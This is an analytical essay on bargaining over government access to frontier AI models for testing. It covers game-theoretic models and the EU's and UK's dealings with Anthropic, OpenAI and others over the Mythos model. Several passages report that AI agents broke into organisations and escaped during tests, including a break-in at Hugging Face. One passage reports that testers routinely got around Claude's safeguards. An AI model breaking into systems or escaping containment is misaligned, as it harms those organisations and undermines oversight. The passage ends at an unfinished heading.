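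Delay is much less likely if one side is clearly weaker. Suppose the developer can sell its model during the talks, so its discount rate is only 2 percent a month. A patient developer needs little encouragement to wait, so the regulator's rate of concession drops to 1.5 percent a month. At that rate, the regulator would take far longer than the developer to prove that it was unyielding. Abreu and Gul show that the weaker side must make up the difference by giving in at the start with some probability, here 75 percent. In the remaining cases, the wait averages about 18 months. Long talks are therefore a sign that the two sides are fairly evenly matched, or that each believes it is stronger.

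A modest demand also makes a side stronger. If the regulator asks for 0.5 while the developer still asks for 0.7, and their discount rates are equal again, the developer gives in immediately with a probability of 60 percent. When unyielding types are very rare, that probability is close to 100 percent. Abreu and Gul conclude that delay disappears as unyielding types become rarer, because flexible sides can choose demands that nearly fit together. But in the first example, where both demands stay at 0.7, the average wait is about 13 months however rare the unyielding types are. This kind of delay therefore fits disputes over terms that can't be split, such as the helpful-only version, better than disputes over the number of days for testing.

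*Bargaining and Reputation: Experimental Evidence* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2008) tested the model in a laboratory. When the experimenters introduced obstinate types, the other participants copied them, as the theory implies. Evidence from wage talks fits the model less well. Kennan and Wilson objected that a war of attrition should end with one side winning outright, whereas most wage disputes end in a compromise, and their objection applies to this model too.

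### Concessions that other governments will see

The two sides in Abreu and Gul's model negotiate only once, whereas an AI developer may have to negotiate with the British, American and European authorities over the same AI system. If the British agency gets the helpful-only version, the others can open by asking for it too. Schelling noted that a negotiator with many other talks under way can convincingly stake its reputation on any one of them, while an opponent with no other talks can't.

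Abreu and Gul don't include losses in other negotiations, but we can add them to the example in which each side demands 0.7. Suppose that if the developer concedes to one agency, the precedent makes it lose 0.04 in each of its talks with five other governments. Conceding is then worth 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 to the developer, while holding out until the agency gives in is still worth 0.7. If the agency has no such losses and knows about the developer's, it gives in at once 83 percent of the time, so the precedent strengthens the developer's position and delay is rare.

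Agencies have precedents to protect too, since each negotiates with several developers. An agency that accepts the public interface from one company will find it hard to demand more from the next. If both sides lose 0.2 elsewhere by conceding, each now concedes at

0.05 × 0.1 / 0.6 = 0.83 percent a month,

and the average wait rises from 13 months to about 59. No developer would negotiate for five years over a model that it will replace within one. The comparison still shows that precedent slows agreement most when both sides fear it.

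Either side can weaken this motive by keeping the terms secret, because terms set a precedent only if others learn of them. Schelling (1980), in the book version of the essay, also points out that a side can escape its commitment if the final deal is hard to compare with its opening position. For example, a developer that has vowed never to share a helpful-only model might let its own engineers run the agency's tests on one. Secrecy works less well when allied governments tell each other what they have obtained.

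A developer's own statement is poor evidence that it is protecting a precedent. Schelling calls "If I did it for you I'd have to do it for everyone else" a universally exploited defence, and a company can use it whether or not it is true. A developer might also refuse because access is risky or expensive, or because it is waiting to see what others obtain, as Kuhn and Gu suggested for wage talks. The following would help to separate precedent from these other motives:

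- The developer rejects a term when the agreement will be public, then accepts the same term under a confidentiality clause. If its real concern were the cost or the risk of a leak, the clause would make little difference.
- It asks for wording that the deal creates no precedent, or for a promise not to show the terms to other governments.
- It fights longest over the first agreement of a given kind, and then quickly gives others similar terms.
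- Internal documents from before the refusal estimate what other governments would ask for.

The first is the strongest evidence, because the two offers differ only in who will learn of the deal. The third is weaker, since later deals could also come faster because the preparatory work is already done. Without evidence of this kind, the precedent motive is only a reasonable guess about AI companies.

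### Deals in the last seconds

Negotiators who hold out often give way just before a deadline. *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), by Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker, reports the best-known experiments on this. Pairs of anonymous players exchanged messages by computer to divide 100 lottery tickets, and each player's share of the tickets was their chance of winning a prize. Each pair had roughly ten minutes to agree and got nothing if time ran out. About two in five agreements came in the last 30 seconds, and around half of those came in the last five seconds. Changing the prizes or what the players knew affected the terms of the deals but had little effect on how heavily they clustered near the deadline.

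In the experiments, waiting cost the players nothing until time ran out, so they show that people use the time they have, but not that people will wait when it costs them money. Lawsuits are a better test because litigants' legal bills grow while they wait. In a sample that Gerald Williams described in 1983, 70 percent of cases settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13 percent on the day itself. Some may have settled late because the lawyers didn't study them closely enough to settle until they had to prepare for trial.

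*Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining* (Simsek and Yildiz, 2016) cites the 2011 deal to raise the US government's debt limit. Party leaders agreed on 31 July, and Congress passed the law on 2 August, one day before the Treasury would have defaulted.

### Why would anyone wait for a deadline?

Private information is one reason parties hold out and then reach deals at deadlines. As in the screening example, a fixed end to the talks makes the regulator's threat to walk away credible. William Fuchs and Andrzej Skrzypacz analysed this in *Bargaining with Deadlines and Private Information* (2013), where the uninformed side makes all the offers, as often as it likes, until a fixed date.

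Suppose an access deal would create a total gain between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the developer knows the gain. In each offer, the regulator asks for an amount p of the gain, and on the last day the developer accepts if the gain is larger than p. If the developers that have not settled by then have gains between 0 and k, the regulator's expected payoff is p(k − p)/k, which is highest when p is k/2. Half of the remaining developers accept this final offer and the other half never settle.

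Before the last day, the regulator gradually improves its offers, and the developers with the most to gain accept first. If both sides have a discount rate of r and the deadline is T months away, the model implies that the share of developers still holding out on the last day is

k = exp(−2(exp(rT) − 1)).

The table uses a discount rate of 5 percent a month.

| Time until the deadline | Settle before the last day | Settle on the last day | Never settle |
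|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| 3 months | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 6 months | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 9 months | 68% | 16% | 16% |

When the deadline is only a month away, more than four in five of the deals come on the last day. A near deadline also prevents many deals, because the regulator makes a tough final offer that many developers refuse. These failures depend on a deal being worth nothing after the deadline. If the parties could still reach a reasonable deal afterwards, they would have less reason to settle on the last day.

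Parties may also hold out because they are optimistic. Yildiz found in earlier work that optimistic players wait when a deadline is near. Simsek and Yildiz explain why they wait for some dates and not others. In their model, bargaining power changes only after important events such as elections. Players know how strong they are today, but both may expect the next event to favour them.

In the main example, each of two players expects to have three quarters of the bargaining power after a certain date. Power will then stay fixed, and each player will get a share equal to their power. If a dollar on that date is worth more than two thirds of a dollar today, each expects more than 2/3 × 3/4, or half a dollar, from waiting, so no division of a dollar today can satisfy both. If another event will soon follow, a change in power affects the final shares less, so the players have less reason to wait,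 as in the earlier case where the safety record had less effect on the terms.

Parties therefore wait for dates after which bargaining power will not change for a long time. An election is one such date. Simsek and Yildiz cite David Mayhew's finding that Congress enacted 25 percent fewer important laws in the two years before a presidential election than in the two years after. A deadline has a similar effect, because little time remains afterwards for power to change again. The effect is weaker, but still present, when nobody knows exactly when the deadline will fall. In models where power changes from one offer to the next, even slight uncertainty about the date removes the effect. Uncertainty about deadlines matters for AI because launch dates slip.

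New legal powers, such as those the European Commission gained over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, can also be worth waiting for. But a known shift in power doesn't cause delay by itself. Suppose that both sides expect the regulator to get 60 percent of the surplus once its powers begin in three months. With a monthly discount factor of 0.95, the regulator needs 51 percent today and the developer 34 percent, so they can settle now. If the developer thinks the new powers are weak and expects 60 percent for itself, the two need 103 percent and will wait. (Settling early also requires each side to trust the other to keep to the deal after the powers begin.)

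*What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (Wittbrodt, 2025) proposes a different explanation. In its model, two sides must choose between two courses of action, with no way to compensate the loser. A bargainer who doesn't know how much time has passed can rationally refuse a final offer close to the deadline. Government negotiators know the date, but they may not know when a company plans to launch, which could leave them in a similar position.

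### The release date and the next model

Talks about pre-deployment evaluation have a natural deadline in the model's release, but the last useful day to sign comes earlier because the tests take time. If a model launches in ten weeks and thorough testing takes four, the parties have six weeks to agree. A lawsuit can be settled just before trial without reducing the value of the settlement, but an agency that signs just before a launch has no time left to run the tests it bargained for.

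The release date also differs from the deadline in Roth's experiments, where both players lost everything if they didn't agree in time. If access talks fail, the developer can usually launch anyway and collect its revenue, while the agency loses most of what it wanted. As the date approaches, the agency therefore faces most of the pressure to accept poor terms, though the developer faces some too if it wants to announce at launch that government experts have tested its model.

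The deadline is less clear when a company releases a model to selected customers before the public. According to GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, developers released several models this way in the first five months of 2026. An agency may think the deadline passed when the first outside customer got access, while the developer thinks testing can continue until the public launch.

Once the model is on the market, the two sides face a second source of time pressure. Testers can still learn about the model, but the results lose much of their value when the developer replaces it. Suppose that each month there is a one-in-six chance that a new model appears and makes access to the old one worthless to both sides. In the example where both demand 0.7 and have a discount rate of 5 percent, this has the same effect as adding 17 percentage points to that rate, so each side concedes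 at a rate of 16 percent a month instead of 3.75 percent. The talks last only two months on average, but about a third of them end without agreement because the model is out of date.

Talks can look more successful than they are if the agency gets access only after a model is outdated. A developer that refused to hand over the helpful-only version of its best model may readily agree a year later, once it has a better one. The agency can then report an agreement, though it has learned little about the models people are using. Signing dates alone don't show this, so a fair measure of delay should compare the date of access with the release dates of the model and its successor.

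### Deadlines that one side sets

The developer chooses the launch date and can do so with the talks in mind. Schelling compares commitment in bargaining to a driver who speeds up until he can't stop, so the other driver has to give way. A developer that has booked advertising and promised customers a date is in a similar position, and the agency can either take the access on offer or get none before the launch. Schelling also remarks that a side that prefers the status quo can sometimes keep it by being unavailable to negotiate, which helps the developer.

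Suppose access before the launch is worth 100 to the two sides together, and the developer will make the last offer. On the final day, the agency accepts a package worth 5 to it because the alternative is nothing. If both sides are sure of this, they should agree on similar terms at the start. The deadline then greatly changes the terms, but it isn't the reason they agree early, since the players in Rubinstein's model, which has no deadline, also settle on the first day.

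The deadline can even delay agreement if the agency doubts the date. Suppose the agency thinks there is an even chance that the launch will slip and that the two sides will then split the 100 equally, so it expects 27.5 from waiting a month. The developer is certain that the date will hold and expects 95. Even after discounting by 5 percent, they want 116 between them, more than the 100 available, so they wait until the launch either slips or goes ahead. Companies that have postponed launches before will find it harder to convince an agency that a date is firm.

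A deadline controlled by one side may also help both. Ozyurt (2015), in *'Take it or Leave it' Offers*, adds the option of a deadline to talks in which either side might be obstinate, as in Abreu and Gul's model. Letting one negotiator set a date and leave shifts bargaining power, but it also makes the outcome efficient, provided the threat to leave is credible. A developer that intends to launch anyway can make that threat more credibly than an agency whose job is to test models.

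A regulator can put the cost of its deadline on the developer by barring sales until the tests are complete. American law similarly threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges if the Americans could not inspect their auditors. An AI developer might respond by leaving the market. GovAI studied 375 releases by four developers between June 2018 and May 2026 and found that 11 percent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all. It tentatively attributed most such cases in the EU and UK to regulation. Data protection law appeared to be the main obstacle, and the study found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed a release. These figures don't measure access talks, but they make a threat to withhold a model more believable, particularly from Meta, which delayed or withheld about 26 percent of its releases in the EU.

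A regulator facing such a threat may be tempted to allow more time. *Optimal deadlines for agreements* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2011) finds that the effect of an extension depends on why concessions have stopped. An extension hurts parties who are stalling and would start conceding again just before the deadline, because it postpones those concessions, but it helps parties who are deadlocked and would never concede before the current deadline. A regulator that sees only a silent developer can't easily tell stalling from deadlock.

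## Why did the EU wait months for access to Anthropic's Mythos?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did not get to test a version of it until September. The European Commission could only ask for access until 2 August, when it gained the legal power to demand it. ENISA got access less than six weeks later. But Anthropic had already offered access in May, and several other things changed over the same summer, so the new power may not be why ENISA got access.

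### What the Commission can demand

The European Commission's mildest tool under the AI Act is its Article 91 power to request documents and information. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, list what the developer has to supply, set a deadline and specify the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The AI Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first.

To access the model itself, the Commission must use its power to conduct evaluations under Article 92. The AI Office must first consult the European AI Board, where the member states sit. It can then evaluate a model if the information obtained under Article 91 is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.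 The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work and may request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.

If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the European Commission can use Article 93 to ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding, which would help with the problem of unenforceable promises.

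Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently refusing access. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower ceiling of 1 percent for refusing access or information, but the official text contains no such tier. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

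The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the detailed rules, came out on 21 July 2026 and took effect on 10 August. It lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and everything the developer's own employees can see. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, which British testers had also wanted guaranteed. In urgent cases, if there is prima facie evidence of an infringement, it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. Developers had some warning, because MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* described a draft that already covered source code, weights and hosting.

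On paper, the Commission can now demand almost everything that developers and regulators bargain over. But this power belongs to the Commission and its AI Office, and none of the four articles mentions ENISA. It was also unclear how far the Act applied to Mythos, which only selected partners could use. Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, later reported that some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market, and Anthropic could perhaps have argued that Mythos was not yet on the market.

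### Outside evaluators in the Code of Practice

Developers can show that they meet the Act's requirements by following a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2024 and 2025 with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. One disputed point was whether developers should have to let outsiders test their models. The first draft, of November 2024, covered independent experts in general terms. Under the third, of March 2025, developers of the most capable models were to obtain an independent external assessment before putting a model on the market, unless they could show that the model was safe enough without one. The final version kept outside evaluation as the rule, with exceptions for a model that is about as safe as one already assessed and for a developer that looks early for a qualified evaluator but can't find one.

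The Act called for a finished code by 2 May 2025, but the Commission did not publish it until 10 July. The Commission said that participants had asked for more time to comment. Google and other large developers had also complained that the drafts went further than the Act. Copyright was at least as contentious as testing, so the clause about evaluators does not explain the delay on its own.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Mistral signed the code, but Meta did not. The code did little to help the EU get access to Mythos, because it requires a company to use outside evaluators but lets the company choose them. Neither ENISA nor the AI Office has a right to be chosen. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos early on, and Anthropic could have cited that testing to meet the requirement.

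### From the announcement to the September tests

Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it let vetted organisations use the model to find and repair flaws before criminals could exploit them. According to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026), the programme had about 40 partners, and the British institute was the only one outside the United States.

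At a press briefing in May, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that he described the exchanges as good but would not speculate about access. OpenAI had approached the Commission on its own initiative and offered its new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. Regnier said this would be an ideal outcome for the Anthropic talks too.

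He could not yet say who in the EU would use OpenAI's model. The candidates were ENISA, the AI Office and DG Connect, the Commission department for digital policy. When a journalist asked how the EU would keep the access itself from becoming a security risk, he said only that the Commission would take precautions where needed. In May, thirty members of the European Parliament called for ENISA to be able to test the new systems, according to TecnoAndroid, another Italian site.

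Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos in late May, after a meeting in San Francisco. Regnier confirmed the offer on 1 June, when the terms were still open. Info.sk adds that the two sides had yet to settle what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return. That would be a remarkable demand, and the Bloomberg and AFP reports don't mention it, so the claim needs better evidence.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports months of wrangling over the type and scope of access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In June, Anthropic released a new version, Mythos 5, to approved partners. The White House restricted foreign access to Mythos and later eased the limits, but foreign institutions were still unsure what access they would have.

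The AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq, a site for legal commentary, reports that one set covered model security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market. The Commission did not name the recipients, though its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. A second set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies.

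On 10 September, Regnier announced that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. It did not get Mythos 5.1, which was already the latest version.

| Starting point | Date in 2026 | Time until 10 September |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announces Mythos | early April | about 5 months |
| Anthropic offers ENISA access | late May | about 3.5 months |
| Mythos 5 goes to partners | June | about 3 months |
| The Commission's powers begin | 2 August | 39 days |
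| First binding information requests | 29 August | 12 days |

News reports measured the wait from different starting points. TecnoAndroid counted five months from the announcement, which is how long the EU waited for any version of Mythos. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counted from the release to partners, which gives the wait for the version the EU received. For bargaining theory, the date of Anthropic's offer matters more than either. The offer came about seven weeks after the announcement, so roughly two thirds of the five months, about fifteen weeks, passed after the company had agreed in principle.

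### Did the Commission formally ask?

The Commission could not make a binding request before 2 August. Christoph noted in May that the AI Office could only engage informally with developers until then. It could still have sent Anthropic a letter, but when a Bloomberg journalist asked at the May briefing whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos, Regnier avoided the question. Bloomberg later wrote that the offer came after lobbying by the EU, which suggests that officials had asked in some form.

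The Commission most probably asked for access informally and never formally demanded it. From August it could have ordered access under Article 92, but no such decision has become public. Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, which sounds more like a voluntary arrangement than an order. The requests of 29 August were for information, not for access to a model. TecnoAndroid presented ENISA's tests as one of the first uses of the new access power, but it attributed that power to Article 55, which sets out developers' duties. An order under Article 92 would also have given access to the Commission or to experts it had appointed, and nothing suggests that it appointed ENISA.

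### OpenAI's model a week after launch

ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, when it received Mythos 5, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). TecnoAndroid reports that ENISA got Astra about a week after launch. The site has errors elsewhere, but the dates support this claim, because OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September and Regnier said a week later that ENISA had it.

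Comparing OpenAI's one week with Anthropic's three months isn't quite fair, because the EU and OpenAI had been discussing access since May, when the subject was GPT-5.5 Cyber. By September they had had four months to decide who would use the models and how to protect them. Mythos 5 seems to have been the first Anthropic model that ENISA tested. GPT-5.5 Cyber would be a fairer comparison, but the news reports don't give the date ENISA could first use it.

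The reports also omit which version of Astra ENISA received. If it was the ordinary product that customers can already buy, providing it in a week is not very impressive. Mythos 5 was available only to approved partners, so sharing it was riskier for Anthropic.

OpenAI may have wanted a deal more than Anthropic did. OpenAI's offer in May made Anthropic look uncooperative, and the Commission's spokesman reinforced that impression by comparing the two companies in front of journalists. Anthropic already had the British institute as an official tester, so it had less to gain from adding another.

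Both companies gave ENISA access only after they had started to release the model, so neither case was a pre-deployment evaluation.

### Testing the explanations

Neither side has said publicly why it took all summer to agree on terms. Anthropic said it restricted Mythos to let vetted organisations repair flaws first, and it declined to comment in September. The Commission said it wanted a clear view of the risks and that more models as powerful as Mythos were on the way. Any account of the delay must therefore rely on the dates and the little that is known about the terms.

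**Private information.** Anthropic knew much better than the Commission how much of a burden access would be, and prolonged negotiating over its type and scope is consistent with screening. But the two sides were meeting every week or two in the spring, and in the screening example, offers at that pace produce a deal within a couple of weeks, not fifteen. Doubt about whether a model is hazardous can cause longer waits, but it is a poor explanation here because Anthropic had announced that Mythos was too dangerous to release widely. The sequence of offers would show whether either side was screening, but neither has published it.

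Anthropic may have feared that Mythos would leak if it gave the EU access. This explanation has some direct support, because journalists raised the issue in May and the Commission had no details to give. Anthropic had let the British institute in, so it can't have objected to government testers as such. But it had worked with that institute before, whereas in May the EU hadn't decided which body would hold even OpenAI's model, so Anthropic couldn't check that body's security. I find this explanation convincing for the weeks before the offer, but less so for the weeks after it, when both sides knew that ENISA would be the tester. Vetting an agency takes time, but fifteen weeks is a long time to spend on it.

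Choosing ENISA may have eased any worry that test findings would be used to fine Anthropic. ENISA doesn't enforce the AI Act, so its testers aren't the officials who can impose fines. Nothing public shows whether ENISA promised to keep its findings from those officials.

Anthropic may have hesitated because other governments could ask for whatever it gave ENISA. The two sides have not published their terms, which would limit the precedent, but the secrecy could also be for security. No stronger evidence of this motive has come to light, such as a term that Anthropic rejected in public but accepted in confidence. The exclusion of Mythos 5.1 is weak evidence that Anthropic was trying to stop one deal from leading to the next, because the EU was not a special case. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the British institute, which had tested the original Mythos, didn't get 5.1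 either.

**The Commission's new powers** explain the timing of the deal better than its terms. Under them, the Commission could have demanded the latest version of Mythos for its own AI Office, with as much access as Anthropic's employees have, but a different agency got an older version. The offer also came more than two months before the powers took effect.

The Commission also could not have forced Anthropic to give access by 10 September. It later sent Anthropic and OpenAI requests for information in October and received the replies on 24 November, three to eight weeks later. At that pace, a request sent on 2 August would have brought a reply between late August and late September, and an order for access would have come after that. The AI Office could have skipped the request for information by citing systemic risk, but it would still have had to consult the Board and set a deadline.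 The Commission's powers could therefore have mattered only as a threat. Taking Mythos off the market would have been a weak threat, since only approved partners could use it. Fines would have been a stronger one, since they depend on a company's worldwide turnover.

Optimism on both sides may have delayed the deal. A coming shift in power delays a deal only if the two sides disagree about how large the shift will be, and here they may have disagreed. The Commission could have expected a lot from its new powers. Anthropic could have expected little from them, because the AI Office was badly understaffed for its task, according to Christoph, and nobody had tested whether the Act covered a model restricted to partners. Such expectations would explain why the talks continued through June and July and ended soon after the powers took effect. But this explanation would fit any negotiation that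 ends shortly after an important date. To confirm it, we would need to know what each side expected in June.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. The disclosure came two months after the offer of access, so the incidents can't explain why Anthropic made it. They may have helped to close the deal by giving the company a reason to show that it welcomed scrutiny. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew, so relations were evidently good enough for that. But the incidents could equally have slowed the deal. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) traces Anthropic's breaches to a set-up mistake at an outside testing partner, which is a good reason to inspect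 the next outside tester's set-up more carefully.

**American limits.** Bloomberg reports that White House restrictions complicated the talks, the only outside cause that a news report identifies directly. The restrictions would also explain part of the contrast with OpenAI, because those Bloomberg describes applied to two Anthropic models. While they were in force, Anthropic may have been unable to provide the access it had offered, whatever terms ENISA accepted. That part of the delay would not count as wasteful, since signing sooner would not have avoided it. But Bloomberg gives no dates for the restrictions, so we can't tell whether they held up the talks for two weeks or for most of the summer. They probably don't explain the seven weeks before the offer, because Bloomberg says they complicated the talks that followed it.

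The evidence suggests that the delay had two stages. Until late May, Anthropic was limiting access to a dangerous model and the EU had not settled who should test it. After that, the American limits probably caused much of the delay, and the approach of the new powers may have given both sides a reason first to wait and then to finish. This is a judgment about what is likely, and the same facts could support giving more weight to leaks.

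A single case can't show which explanation is right, because too much happened at once. The Commission's powers began three days after Anthropic disclosed its incidents, so the timing of a deal soon afterwards can't separate their effects. OpenAI isn't a good comparison, because its model, earlier talks with the EU and treatment by the White House all differed from Anthropic's. The next negotiation may be more informative. If ENISA waits months again, even though the powers are in place and it has already tested one Anthropic model, then neither missing powers nor first-time preparation can have been the main obstacle. A quick deal would be harder to interpret, because it would fit both explanations.

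### The October requests and the planned proceedings

The Commission has since used its powers mainly to ask about the July incidents. Virkkunen called a meeting of the Act's scientific panel on 9 October, and that month the AI Office sent requests for information to Anthropic and OpenAI. The Commission had not opened formal proceedings, although Punto Informatico called this an investigation. According to KultureGeek, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which of them affected European companies and how the two developers had changed their risk assessments. It had sent each company two requests by 24 November, when the replies came in.

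In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision might slip to January. The report relies on unnamed sources. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

Any case would raise the question of whether the Act covers models that a developer is still testing. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The companies can point to the Act's exemption for research, but KultureGeek notes that Article 55 requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that arise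 during development.

Proceedings could make the next access talks harder, because Anthropic and OpenAI would be negotiating over new models with an institution that was also deciding whether to fine them. They would have more reason to worry about where testers' findings end up. But proceedings could also make the talks easier. The Commission has to take a developer's commitments into account when it sets a fine, so a company under investigation may be willing to promise more.

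## How did Britain's voluntary access hold up?

Britain's AI Security Institute tested the first version of Mythos before Anthropic released it, about five months before ENISA could test any version. The Commission was then waiting for legal powers, but the British institute has none and relies on promises that AI companies made in 2023. Those promises gave it little access at first and much more later, but the American government interrupted the arrangement in September 2026.

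### The promises of 2023

In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic visited Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in Downing Street, and each agreed to let his government test new models before release. Sunak announced the next month that the companies would give "early or priority access". According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), the two sides had negotiated this wording but not the technical details, and a small team of officials was still working out what the phrase meant.

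The government first asked for the models' weights, and the companies refused outright. They had spent millions of dollars protecting the weights from theft, and if one government got them, others would ask too. Officials soon realised that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake. Probably no deal that included the weights would have left both sides better off, so the talks could only succeed once the government asked for something else. TIME's account suggests that fear of a precedent can contribute to a refusal, though here it is hard to separate from fear of a leak.

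To protect the integrity of the tests, the companies agreed not to keep logs or make individual testers identify themselves. In return, the testers would not type classified information into the models. They could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, because a model that gives expert advice on one can do the same for the other. The testers had to trust the companies not to keep logs, but leaving classified information out of their prompts limited the damage if a company did.

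In November 2023, Sunak hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. In the resulting statement, included in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), leaders of ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including Meta, Microsoft and xAI, recognised the importance of working together on testing and acknowledged that models should be tested externally before and after release. But no company promised to hand over a particular model, give testers a set number of days or postpone a launch after a bad result.

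The statement was also vague about which government should do the testing. Governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries". They would plan to share the results with countries where a model would be deployed. On a strict reading, this made the United States responsible for most of the models that Britain wanted to test.

Sunak described the outcome more firmly, as a "landmark agreement" to test new models before release. The UK government presented it in a press release as a move away from leaving safety entirely to the companies. Both sides could sign the text in November because it was loose and left the hard questions for later.

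### Who had promised what?

Within three months, the companies were raising hard questions about the tests. In February 2024, *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024) relayed a Financial Times report that they wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault. They also wanted the institute to work faster. Sources close to the companies pointed out that the firms had no legal duty to change or delay a product because of the tests.

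Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, replied that companies had agreed to let governments test models before release and that the institute was putting this into practice. A government spokesperson said that if testers found risks, the government would expect companies to take "any relevant action ahead of launching". The statement left unclear which findings would count as risks and how much companies would have to do about them.

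In April 2024, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute a model before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had launched Claude 3 in March without a test by the institute. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, collected the companies' replies in its newsletter. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta argued that, as an American company, it should only have to follow American rules. Other company sources mentioned the risk of leaks and slower releases.

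The newsletter concluded that nobody should trust AI companies to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests. Some readers objected that nobody had published a specific commitment for the companies to break. One reader suggested that there had been a verbal agreement and that the companies had violated its spirit. The newsletter's author then rewrote the opening paragraph to describe the evidence more carefully. The objection is sound, because nothing the companies did contradicts the Bletchley statement. However, no company is known to have defended itself by denying that it had made a promise.

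Clark's reply suggests practical delays, which should shrink with experience. Meta, however, objected to answering to a second government at all, and more preparation would not change that. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies couldn't jump through hoops in every jurisdiction.

### From chat access to disabled safeguards

The AI Security Institute's first published results, announced in its *Fourth progress report* in May 2024, came from models that were already public. By November it had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Anthropic had gone from no pre-release test to one within the year, which suggests the obstacles Clark described were real but fairly easy to overcome.

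Access also became deeper. Whittaker's account of OpenAI showed that by 2025 British testers were working with helpful-only variants and could read a safety monitor's reasoning. In May 2026, the institute tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April. The checkpoint completed one simulated cyberattack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The institute was following a model through its development, as it had hoped to do in 2024.

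The companies got free expert testing in return for access. The institute had £100 million of public money, around ten times the budget of its American counterpart, and had hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It believed companies came forward because it was "world leading", according to *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024). In joint tests with the American institute, it found that people could routinely get around the safeguards of a version of Claude, a weakness a developer would want to know about before criminals found it.

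The British government quickly got results it could use. In April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, the government warned business leaders in an open letter that the institute had found the model substantially better at cyberattacks than any it had assessed before. The institute also estimated that models' cyberattack capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously.

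The companies also benefited from the institute's discretion. When it published its results in May 2024, it would not name the models, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. In January 2026, a Member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the same pre-deployment access as Google DeepMind had for Gemini 3. The minister replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on its access, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This silence probably made companies more willing to take part, but it also means the public seldom learns when a company refuses access. TIME noted that the institute also often didn't disclose whether companies had acted on its findings.

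In one case that became public, Google reportedly shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing an experimental version in March 2025. It published its first safety documentation for the model some weeks after the release. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments that companies had made in Seoul the year before. Google replied that it was keeping the commitments and that the institute had been among its outside testers.

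Both accounts can be accurate, because the Seoul commitments set no date for outside evaluation. A company can also argue that releasing an experimental version is part of testing and that the real launch comes later. Almost two years after Bletchley, the two sides had still not agreed on which date counts as the launch.

### A missed model and an American request

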